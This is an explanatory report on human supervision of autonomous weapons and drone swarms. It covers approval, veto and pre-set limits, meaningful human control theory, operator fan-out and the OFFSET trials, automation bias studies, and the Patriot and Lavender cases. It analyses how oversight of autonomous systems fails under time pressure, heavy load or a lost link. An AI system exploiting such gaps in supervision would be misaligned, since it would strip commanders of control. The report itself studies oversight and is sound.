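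These limits constrain a small group much more than a state. For the next few years, a group without a state's help seems more likely to attack with dozens or hundreds of drones than with hundreds of thousands. Even the smaller attack could be one of the worst terrorist attacks in history. A state could build many more drones and use them for weeks against people who could not shoot back. No known swarm could kill as many people at once as a nuclear bomb dropped on a city, so whether swarms count as weapons of mass destruction depends partly on how many deaths the term requires.

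### Could autonomy spare civilians?

Some researchers think autonomous weapons could protect civilians better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines feel no fear or anger and do not need to protect themselves. A machine could therefore hold its fire until it was certain of a threat, while a frightened soldier might shoot sooner. CNAS lists greater accuracy and less emotional decisions as possible benefits, and reports that some observers think refusing to use such weapons could conflict with the laws of war.

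The conduct of human soldiers gives this argument some support. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of soldiers agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians. Horowitz adds that tired or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes.

But removing anger does not prevent the civilian deaths that occur when calm attackers misidentify a target or accept too much risk to bystanders. A machine also lacks the reluctance that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting. A government that wants revenge can send a swarm without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

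Claims about precision often confuse hitting a target accurately with choosing the right one. Kirichenko's estimate of the strike accuracy of Ukrainian drones, for example, concerns hitting a target that a pilot chose. To spare civilians, an autonomous weapon would also have to choose its targets correctly.

To test the humanitarian claim, researchers would need records of attacks made with and without a person's approval, against similar targets in similar places. A fair test would compare the weapon with a person who has the same cameras and software rather than with a frightened soldier with a rifle. Independent investigators would have to count the dead, because a weapon that mistook a bus for a military truck would record the attack as a success.

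Researchers would also need data on many attacks. Suppose civilians die in 2% of attacks that a person approves and in 1% of autonomous ones. Researchers would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The attacks would have to take place in varied conditions, since a shared flaw could stay hidden through thousands of attacks in good weather.

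Autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths per attack and still increase the total. If they halved the civilian deaths per attack but were cheap enough to triple the number of attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

No army has published records that would allow such a comparison. Ukraine's test of ten autonomous drones left no video to check, and investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike had to rely on wreckage.

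## Roles proposed for human supervisors

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to keep people in control of autonomous weapons. Under some proposals, a person approves or stops attacks as they happen. Under others, people set limits before launch or test the software months in advance. People who act earlier have more time but know less about what the weapon will encounter.

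### Before launch

The earliest of these roles is approving the weapon's tests. The responsible official has to know the conditions in which engineers tested the weapon and where the army plans to use it. This review can take months and doesn't need a radio link to the weapon. An official who rejects a drone because it has never flown in snow may prevent a mistake that thousands of copies would have made. But the official can't foresee every change in the enemy's tactics or know whether a bus will be on a particular road months later.

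After each software update, the official must answer the same questions again, usually in less time, and needs to know what has changed and which old tests still apply. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an article by Scaleout, a Swedish developer of AI for drones, describes sending updated models to entire swarms "without manual intervention". An official could still approve each model first, but such a system makes that approval easy to skip.

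Shortly before an attack, a commander can limit where and for how long the weapons may search, what kinds of target they may search for and how many times they may strike. The commander has to know who is in the area, who might enter it and how reliably the software recognises targets there. After launch, the limits work without a communications link. A limit on the area can keep the weapons away from a hospital, and a cap on strikes reduces the damage from a fault that every drone shares.

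Limits on area, time and number are fairly easy to enforce because a drone can track its position and the time and count its strikes. A limit on target types is weaker because it depends on the recognition software.

### During the attack

A person can change the swarm's goals while it flies, for example by telling it to watch a road instead of a bridge. This requires an occasional communications link and perhaps a few minutes per order. The person must understand how the software will interpret the order, since a swarm told to protect a bridge might chase a passing truck for ten kilometres. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes Australian, American and British soldiers doing similar work on Salisbury Plain in England. They programmed swarms with areas of interest and mission profiles, launching up to six drones at a time, and the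 drones identified targets in the woods by themselves. A supervisor can call a swarm away from a village where fighting has ended, but does not examine each target and so will miss most mistaken identifications.

Airbus (2026) calls the human supervisor a "high-level mission manager" and says this person keeps meaningful human control at all times. The company's demonstration at the ILA air show involved surveillance, so it did not test whether a mission manager could prevent a wrongful strike.

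Approving each target demands more of the operator, who has to judge what the object is, who is nearby and whether the attack is worth the risk. The operator also needs a working link and a clear picture. In January 2026 Auterion (2026) had one operator command three drones that destroyed three targets on a Florida range. One person can look properly at three targets, but if twelve appear at once and each takes 30 seconds, the last decision comes after six minutes. Approval can prevent an attack on a bus that is visible in the picture, but it can't protect refugees hidden under a truck's canvas or civilians who arrive after the operator has approved the strike.

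When the operator has only a veto, the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it. To prevent a mistaken strike, the operator has to notice the mistake in the seconds beforehand, and the communication link has to work throughout. If the link fails or the operator is looking elsewhere, the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon that needs approval would not fire.

Another supervisor can watch the whole swarm and recall it if it behaves abnormally. This person needs reports from many machines, a few minutes to see a pattern and a way to reach every drone. They also need to know what normal behaviour looks like, which is difficult with a learned policy. The hide-and-seek agents that began pushing boxes might have looked faulty to anyone who expected them to run. If a shared fault makes a swarm attack buses, a supervisor who notices after the first two attacks can prevent more, but it will be too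 late to protect the people on those two buses.

If the swarms of two states clash, political leaders may want to pause the fighting. They would need to know what happened, how many people died and what the other side intends. Finding out could take hours and would require contact with the other government as well as their own forces. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre asked how anyone could end a war that runs at superhuman speed, and said there were no good answers yet. Swarms that paused automatically and resumed fighting only on a leader's order would be a partial answer, but the pauses could not prevent the first exchange of fire.

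### One attack under three arrangements

Suppose interceptor drones guard a power station. Radar detects twelve aircraft nine kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres a second. Eleven are attack drones and one is a rescue helicopter, but the software labels all twelve as attack drones with high confidence. The aircraft will arrive in three minutes. The interceptors fly at 100 metres a second and must stop the attackers at least two kilometres out, so the last interceptors must take off within two minutes. An operator needs 15 seconds to check each aircraft on camera. For simplicity, every interceptor hits its target.

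If the operator has to approve each interception, they can check eight of the twelve aircraft in the two minutes available. The helicopter is safe if the operator recognises it or does not get to it, because no interceptor takes off without approval. However, three or four attack drones reach the power station. Two operators could have checked all twelve aircraft in time.

If the operator has only a veto, all the interceptors take off at once and reach the aircraft a minute later. The operator can check four aircraft in that time and, checking in random order, has a one in three chance of getting to the helicopter. Holding the interceptors back for a minute would give the operator 100 seconds instead of 60, enough for six checks, but would leave less time for another attempt if an interceptor missed.

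If humans only set limits in advance, nobody checks anything during the attack. That morning a commander authorised the interceptors to attack anything that flew low and fast towards the station before dawn the next day, and asked civilian aircraft to stay away. The interceptors stop every attack drone, but they also shoot down the helicopter, which was flying around a storm. The commander could have exempted larger aircraft, but would have had to think of it beforehand.

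| | Operator approves each interception | Operator can veto | Limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that a person checks in time | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Attack drones that reach the station | 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue helicopter | Safe if the operator recognises it or never gets to it | One-in-three chance of a check | Shot down unless the limits exempt it |
| If the enemy jams the operator's link | No interceptions | Interceptors attack all twelve aircraft | No change |

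A defender could let software attack the clearest matches and refer only doubtful ones to a person. That would save time, but it would not have protected this helicopter, because the software rated it a clear match.

Armed forces already use some of these arrangements. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, by the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, describes a highly automated weapon that can engage targets by itself but whose crew must authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting their own side. Sparrow and Henschke add that Scharre recommends this arrangement but thinks supervisors who can only veto an engagement may become more common as combat speeds up.

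Companies are also testing swarms against swarms. Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated drones that take off from trucks and form a "wall" in the air to block attackers. Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* reports that five interceptors caught five drones with no human involved in planning or coordination. All five targets were attackers on pre-programmed routes, so the test does not show how the system would respond to a rescue helicopter.

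### Which functions software can replace

In his 2016 work on "centaur warfighting", his name for combat by teams of people and machines, Scharre distinguished three functions of a person in an attack. As essential operator, the person does something the weapon cannot work without, such as steering it. As moral agent, the person judges whether using force is right in the circumstances. As fail-safe, the person steps in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* describes much the same functions as overseer, moral compass and fail-safe.

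Automation can replace the essential operator and often has, as when homing software took over the last part of a drone's flight. Predictions that machines will keep needing human help with such tasks can later prove wrong. An article in War on the Rocks advised armies to learn from "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. These teams once beat computers playing alone, but today's chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

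Software can take over only part of the fail-safe function. An automatic filter can turn a drone back at the edge of its area faster than a person could, but designers can build such checks only for failures they have thought of. The War on the Rocks article calls machine intelligence "brittle" compared with that of people, who can adapt. An operator might recognise the rescue helicopter even if nobody had warned that one could appear, but would still need enough time and a working link to intervene.

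Scharre's best-known example of the moral function comes from his service as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six walked around his team's position, apparently scouting for Taliban fighters. He believes the laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but nobody considered it. He thinks a robot programmed to follow those laws would have fired, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*.

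That doesn't quite follow, since the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and a designer could add a rule against shooting children. But someone would have to write that rule in advance, and designers might not foresee the next case. Scharre also said that an autonomous weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is". Even if software someday made moral judgments that most people agreed with, a person would still have to be responsible for them.

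Sparrow and Henschke expect that many future teams will be "minotaurs", in which AI supervises or commands people. This happens in a mild form whenever software chooses which targets an operator sees first. In the power-station example with a veto, that order determines whether anyone checks the helicopter in time.

The operator may suffer for such a mistake too. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how soldiers who work closely with machines may experience moral injury, the lasting distress of taking part in something they believe was wrong. An operator who never got to the helicopter had little chance of preventing the crash, but might still feel guilty for years and face blame from superiors.

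### Tracking and tracing

A theory of control should explain when it is fair to blame a human supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough. The person might press a button whenever a light comes on, or might not understand what the system can do. Blaming someone who lacked the necessary knowledge and opportunity would be unfair, and courts would find it hard to convict them.

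The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin are responsible for the outcome because they chose that method. The two philosophers extend this theory to people and machines acting together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

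The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons for attacking or holding back. If children are at the target, the system should detect them, and if their presence is a reason to call off the attack, the attack should stop. The system has to respond this way across a range of possible situations, not only in the actual one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified ordinary pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They accept that no system is perfect and leave open how reliable a system has to be.

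The reasons can be those of a designer or a lawmaker instead of the operator, and the system's goals can be bad. A weapon under meaningful human control could therefore still serve a criminal purpose.

The tracing condition requires that investigators can trace an outcome back to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system will let them do what they should in an emergency. If the pilot checks properly but the system has a hidden fault, its designers may be responsible.

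### Do limits set before launch meet these conditions?

Limits on area, time and type of target can satisfy the tracing condition fairly well, because investigators can identify who gave the order that set them. But that person also has to understand how the weapon will behave within those limits. If the software is updated after testing, a commander may launch a weapon whose behaviour nobody has studied. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* offers a record of every model version as an audit trail. This would help investigators find out which software a drone was running, but it wouldn't prove that anyone understood it.

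Tracking is harder, because the commander has to replace observation with a forecast. Suppose an area is empty at launch and civilian vehicles enter it at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/4)

which is about 4% for a ten-minute search, 22% for an hour and 63% for four hours. A commander can therefore make harm much less likely by keeping the search short. But if a bus does enter, the limits do not change in response, and its passengers depend entirely on the recognition software. The system then fails the tracking condition unless that software reliably recognises buses.

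Limits work best when the weapon can measure the few facts that matter, as a Phalanx gun can with missiles at sea. On land, a weapon may need to hold fire because a crew is trying to surrender or a ceasefire has just begun, and a commander who has lost contact with the weapon cannot send it an update about the ceasefire.

### The Swedish test

In January 2026, a small drone running Scaleout's software chose and struck a target on a test range in Sweden. According to InternetUA, it detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's parameters, and someone pressed a button to start it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, drew attention to the test in September and noted that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The map set the bounds within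 which the software chose its target.

Accounts of the human role differ. InternetUA reports that a pilot stood by with a continuous link but never intervened, which would put a human on the loop. Scaleout's own article, from February, describes a flight at Karlskoga with no network connection and no operator in the loop during the pursuit. It also lists different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so the two accounts may describe separate flights. If InternetUA is right about the pilot, the organisers relied on human supervision as well as limits.

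The older Harpy also selects its own target, but it looks only for active radars. The Swedish drone compared several objects and chose among them. Scaleout says its software can also switch to a higher-priority target that comes into view during the mission. Even a commander who knew every vehicle in the area at launch might therefore not know which one the drone would attack.

The ranking reflects one of a commander's reasons, the military value of the target. The test is good evidence that a small drone can choose a target within limits. In neither account, however, did the drone have to recognise civilians or break off an attack because of them, so the test is weak evidence that the limits would keep bystanders safe.

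### Are limits enough?

People who think limits can be enough point out that much of the judgement in an attack comes before anyone fires. The scholar Mark Roorda, whose view Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve meaningful human control through careful planning and choice of weapons. Deveraux (2026) wants the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement process, so that commanders at each level know when they may use the weapon.

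*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) compares AI with artillery and strategic bombing, which also put distance between attackers and the people they harm, and argues that AI does not fundamentally change the moral structure of war. This supports holding a commander responsible for a swarm's attacks. But gunners know roughly where their shell will land, and it usually lands within a minute or so. A commander who sends a swarm to search for four hours doesn't know which vehicles it will attack, or when.

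Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell say that a person must always make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, a position that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast with Roorda's. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, similarly questions whether a person who supervises a drone fleet but cannot intervene in real time has meaningful control. ARI objects on practical grounds that armies need autonomy most when AI's technical weaknesses are most dangerous, such as during communications failures. It wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force.

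Limits seem sufficient for a few minutes of defence against missiles over open sea, where a person could add little. Relying on them is much harder to justify for a long search near civilians, because the commander's knowledge of the area becomes less reliable with each hour. Tight limits also do not protect against a commander who chooses a dangerous target, such as the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

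A near-time decision is worth little if the operator accepts whatever the software recommends. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde asks what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement.

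## Whether a supervisor can control a swarm in practice

To prevent a wrongful attack, a supervisor must have enough time to review it and must judge it correctly. Engineers have studied how many machines one person has time to supervise. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people respond to a machine's advice, usually when making one decision at a time. A few wartime cases are also relevant, but their public records are incomplete.

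### How many machines one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it performs acceptably alone. Interaction time is how long one intervention by a person takes. Together they give the fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

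Suppose each drone can work alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. The fan-out is 270/30 + 1 = 10. While one drone works alone, the person can help the other nine for 30 seconds each before the first needs help again.

If the same person supervises 100 of these drones, each still asks for help about once every 300 seconds, so the supervisor has only 3 seconds for each request. To restore the full 30 seconds, engineers would have to build drones that could work alone for 2,970 seconds, or about 50 minutes.

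Even ten drones is an optimistic figure, because it keeps the person busy every second and assumes that requests arrive one after another. In practice, some arrive together and have to wait. If many drones send requests at random and each request takes *S* seconds, the average wait is

ρ*S* / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of time the person is busy. With 30-second requests, the average wait is 15 seconds when the person is busy half the time, 35 seconds at 70% and 135 seconds at 90%.

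Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found a similar limit when they asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles to new targets in flight. Participants did markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and the researchers suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example could handle seven drones.

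Requests from a swarm also cluster more than the waiting-time formula assumes, because nearby drones detect the same events. If all ten drones request a decision about a convoy at once and the convoy is out of reach after two minutes, the supervisor will have dealt with only four of the requests by then.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, and found that both overestimated it. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone and how long its supervisor thinks it can. In one example, fan-out falls from 10 to about 4 if the supervisor checks a drone every 100 seconds although it could work alone for 270. If the supervisor trusts the drone for too long, it may perform badly for several minutes before anyone looks.

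The formula measures a supervisor's workload but not the quality of their judgement. Someone who approves every request after a 3-second glance has a fan-out of 91, while someone who studies each one for 30 seconds has a fan-out of 10, so careless supervision scores higher. The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone might fly safely for an hour but mistake a bus for a military truck in the first minute, and if its software classifies the bus with high confidence, it will not alert the supervisor.

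### The OFFSET field trials

The largest published tests of one person supervising a real swarm come from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent ground robots and small drones into mock towns at US Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of their team's commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

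The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander assigned tasks, such as surveying a building, instead of steering vehicles, and software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, which the commander could start in phases.

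A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech. Software used these data and the noise level to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, about 3% of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. The share rose to 16% during the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, when the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

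The longest period of overload lasted over four minutes and came when the communications network was failing and almost nothing was flying. Both commanders found it hard to pick out vehicles one by one when they could not rely on the software to do it. One of them described feeling "red lined". Workload therefore depended on both the number of vehicles and how well the system worked.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. Their evidence supports this for the people and tasks they studied, but both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. The researchers could not measure the commanders' visual workload because an eye tracker did not fit with the headset. They instead used average values from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, which may be too low for someone watching a whole town.

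The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. During the visitors' demonstration, the commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. In the largest shift, with 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, two commanders divided the work. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and helped run the network.

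*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team planned for at least 250 physical vehicles but ended up with 183. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that a second team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

The organisers put printed tags, similar to QR codes, on walls and boxes around the town. A robot read a tag's number and looked up what it stood for. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) lists medics, civilians and buildings among the possible meanings. A robot could "neutralise" a hostile tag over a Bluetooth connection. Neither the robots nor the commanders had to work out who was a lawful target, which would have meant telling fighters from civilians, noticing surrenders and weighing a target's military value against the danger to people nearby.

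Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects would produce more errors and might increase the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network was slow and vehicles often lost contact. An operator who had to approve attacks would need that video. Although the trials are good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm's movements, they are weak evidence that the same person could check its targets.

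### Do people accept bad advice from machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Cummings studied automation bias in the same missile-retargeting work, in which operators had to decide which missile in flight to send to a new target. Tests of a simple decision aid suggested that people might accept the computer's choice without looking for evidence against it, and that more automation did not always improve their performance. In related tests of software for planning missile strikes, people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problems.

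Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

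People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator overconfident, though the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer following that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates are low partly because only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong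 advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they were told that testing was incomplete. The description made little difference to the public. The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, but it would help an army only if advisers labelled as tested were more accurate than the others, and in the experiment they were not.

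Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total in which participants received AI advice, so the analysis seems to include many rounds in which the advice matched a person's first answer and there was nothing to change. The researchers accept that some people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it rather than because they distrusted the machine.

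*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a military targeting system that the researchers built. Participants tended towards algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause heavy civilian harm, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, but the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

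The study is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI. But soldiers may approve fewer strikes without being better at catching the wrong ones. If they approved 80% of an officer's recommendations and 70% of a machine's, they would be averse to the machine but might still approve most of its mistakes. The participants also made decisions in an experiment, without a long queue of targets or a commander waiting for results.

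In the 2024 paper *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects. The labels had little effect in either direction, making no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. A supervisor looking at a blurred picture from a distant drone has less reason to trust their own eyes.

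These results can all be right, because people's reliance on a machine depends on the stakes, their training and whether they can check its advice. None of these advice experiments also asked participants to supervise a swarm. A real system would also be right far more often than the advice in the aircraft test. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row may check the next one less carefully than someone whose adviser is wrong half the time.

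### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

The Patriot batteries operated largely automatically, and the army had trained their crews to trust the software. The investigators considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq launched few missiles while the allies flew some 41,000 sorties. Of the Patriots' eleven engagements, nine were against enemy missiles and two were mistaken. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18% error rate unacceptable.

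Even a small error rate can be dangerous when real targets are rare, as when a drone searches for a few military vehicles among many civilian ones. Software that misclassified one friendly flight in 20,000 would make about two mistakes in 41,000 flights, but a crew could come to trust it after watching it identify thousands of aircraft correctly.

The crews also had to rely on a poorly performing electronic system for identifying allied aircraft, and their batteries often received little information from other radars. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to keep Patriot operators vigilant, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe what each operator saw. The shootdowns therefore show that a crew's presence did not prevent the mistakes, but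 not how much automation bias was to blame.

People can also cause a disaster by rejecting correct information. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Friendly aircraft have also been misidentified since the Patriot cases. According to New Lines Magazine, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, though both aviators survived.

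### Brief target reviews in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published claims by anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that helped select people in Gaza as targets. People decide whether to attack, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. The claims are still relevant to supervising a swarm, because they concern people reviewing large numbers of a machine's recommendations.

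One officer said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to the excerpt in Longreads (2024). He said human personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officers knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Lavender's list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims.

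If the account is accurate, the check could have caught very few of those errors, because confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he belongs to an armed group.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said, in a response quoted by The Conversation, that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also described the system as a tool for managing intelligence, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports that the military rejected "outright" the claim that such tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

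Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. But the military described what analysts are required to do, and the officers described what they said happened, so both accounts could be true if some units ignored the rule. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one would help settle the question, but neither side has published any.

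The number of targets alone creates pressure for short reviews. At 20 seconds per name, ten analysts could review 37,000 names in about 21 hours. At ten minutes per name, they would need more than 600 hours. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process finds 100 targets a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. RUSI suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tiredness may all have contributed to hurried reviews. If so, training analysts to distrust the machine would address only part of the problem.

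### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Grouping decisions can greatly reduce the number of requests. The OFFSET commanders found it much easier to give orders to groups of vehicles than to choose vehicles individually. This is evidence for grouping movements, but it does not carry over easily to attacks. Approving 20 vehicles as one target takes 30 seconds instead of ten minutes. If each vehicle has a 2% chance of being civilian, independently of the others, the group has a 33% chance of containing at least one civilian vehicle. A supervisor who approves the group without looking at each vehicle would also approve attacks on any civilian vehicles in it.

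An alert when the software is uncertain would let the supervisor concentrate on doubtful cases. If the software flagged 5 of 100 objects, a supervisor with five minutes would have a minute for each. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people may use such signals, but the researchers described the adviser only in general terms and did not alert the cadets about particular aircraft. OFFSET used tags, so it did not test recognition alerts. The software would also give no alert when it was confident but wrong, as with the rescue helicopter in the power-station example.

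The West Point results give some support for training. But the cadets had chosen a military career, had more experience with AI than the public, and took the test three years later, so their training may not explain the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign similar soldiers to different courses. After the Patriot shootdowns, Army researchers recommended that crews have more expertise and exercise more effective control over the automation, according to Armed Forces Journal. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

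In the Israeli experiments, better explanations reduced people's aversion to AI and changed their decisions. To test whether explanations also improve judgement, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and see whether participants rejected more of them when given better explanations. An explanation could do harm if it made a wrong target look convincing.

After the Patriot shootdowns, wartime commanders imposed a slower default by barring crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. They also told pilots to use a more reliable identification signal, so any later improvement could have come from either change. Requiring approval gives a supervisor a chance to catch a mistake, but does not ensure that the supervisor uses the time well. In a mass attack, the delay may also let enemy missiles through.

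An AI assistant could sort requests, gather evidence or take over routine work when a supervisor becomes overloaded. In a laboratory simulation by Adams's research group, software that adjusted the automation to a supervisor's estimated workload improved performance. Her team wants to let one person control a whole swarm without being overburdened, according to Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics*, but the supervisor in the published simulation handled only one remotely piloted aircraft and made no decisions to attack.

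An assistant that sorts requests also influences what the supervisor considers. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander with only minutes left who sees a single building highlighted by an AI. If the software has already removed the alternatives, studying that building carefully will not reveal them. An assistant trained on the same images as the targeting software might also repeat that software's mistakes.

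Adding a second supervisor is a simpler remedy. In one OFFSET shift, two commanders split the town between them. Researchers measured the workload of one, who never reached overload and said the split had made the work easier. The other felt busier because the two had to coordinate near the boundary. One shift is too little evidence to tell which effect is larger, but a clear division of the area seems to help.

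These tests do not count how many wrongful attacks operators stop and how many lawful ones they block, which is the most important measurement. Researchers could measure both by giving trained operators 10, 50 and then 100 simulated drones, with some mistaken targets included. They could then compare the remedies by their effect on both numbers. Workload and reported trust are useful measures, but a supervisor can report low workload and high trust while approving a wrongful attack.

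### What remains when the link is lost

All these remedies require the supervisor to have contact with the drones. If jamming or a fault cuts the link, the only supervision left is the limits people had already set before launch and any instructions they had given for what to do without contact.

A partial failure can be harder to notice than a complete one. During one OFFSET shift, reports from the vehicles arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. A drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 450 metres in that time, so a supervisor who trusted the display might approve an attack by a drone shown over an empty road when it had already reached a village.

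On another day, some of the older drones began falling from the sky in strong winds. The commander could not recall the others until data from the vehicles was available again. Nobody in the control room could have prevented the first crashes, but a working link might have allowed an earlier recall. In an armed swarm, the same delay could let a shared fault cause more wrongful strikes.

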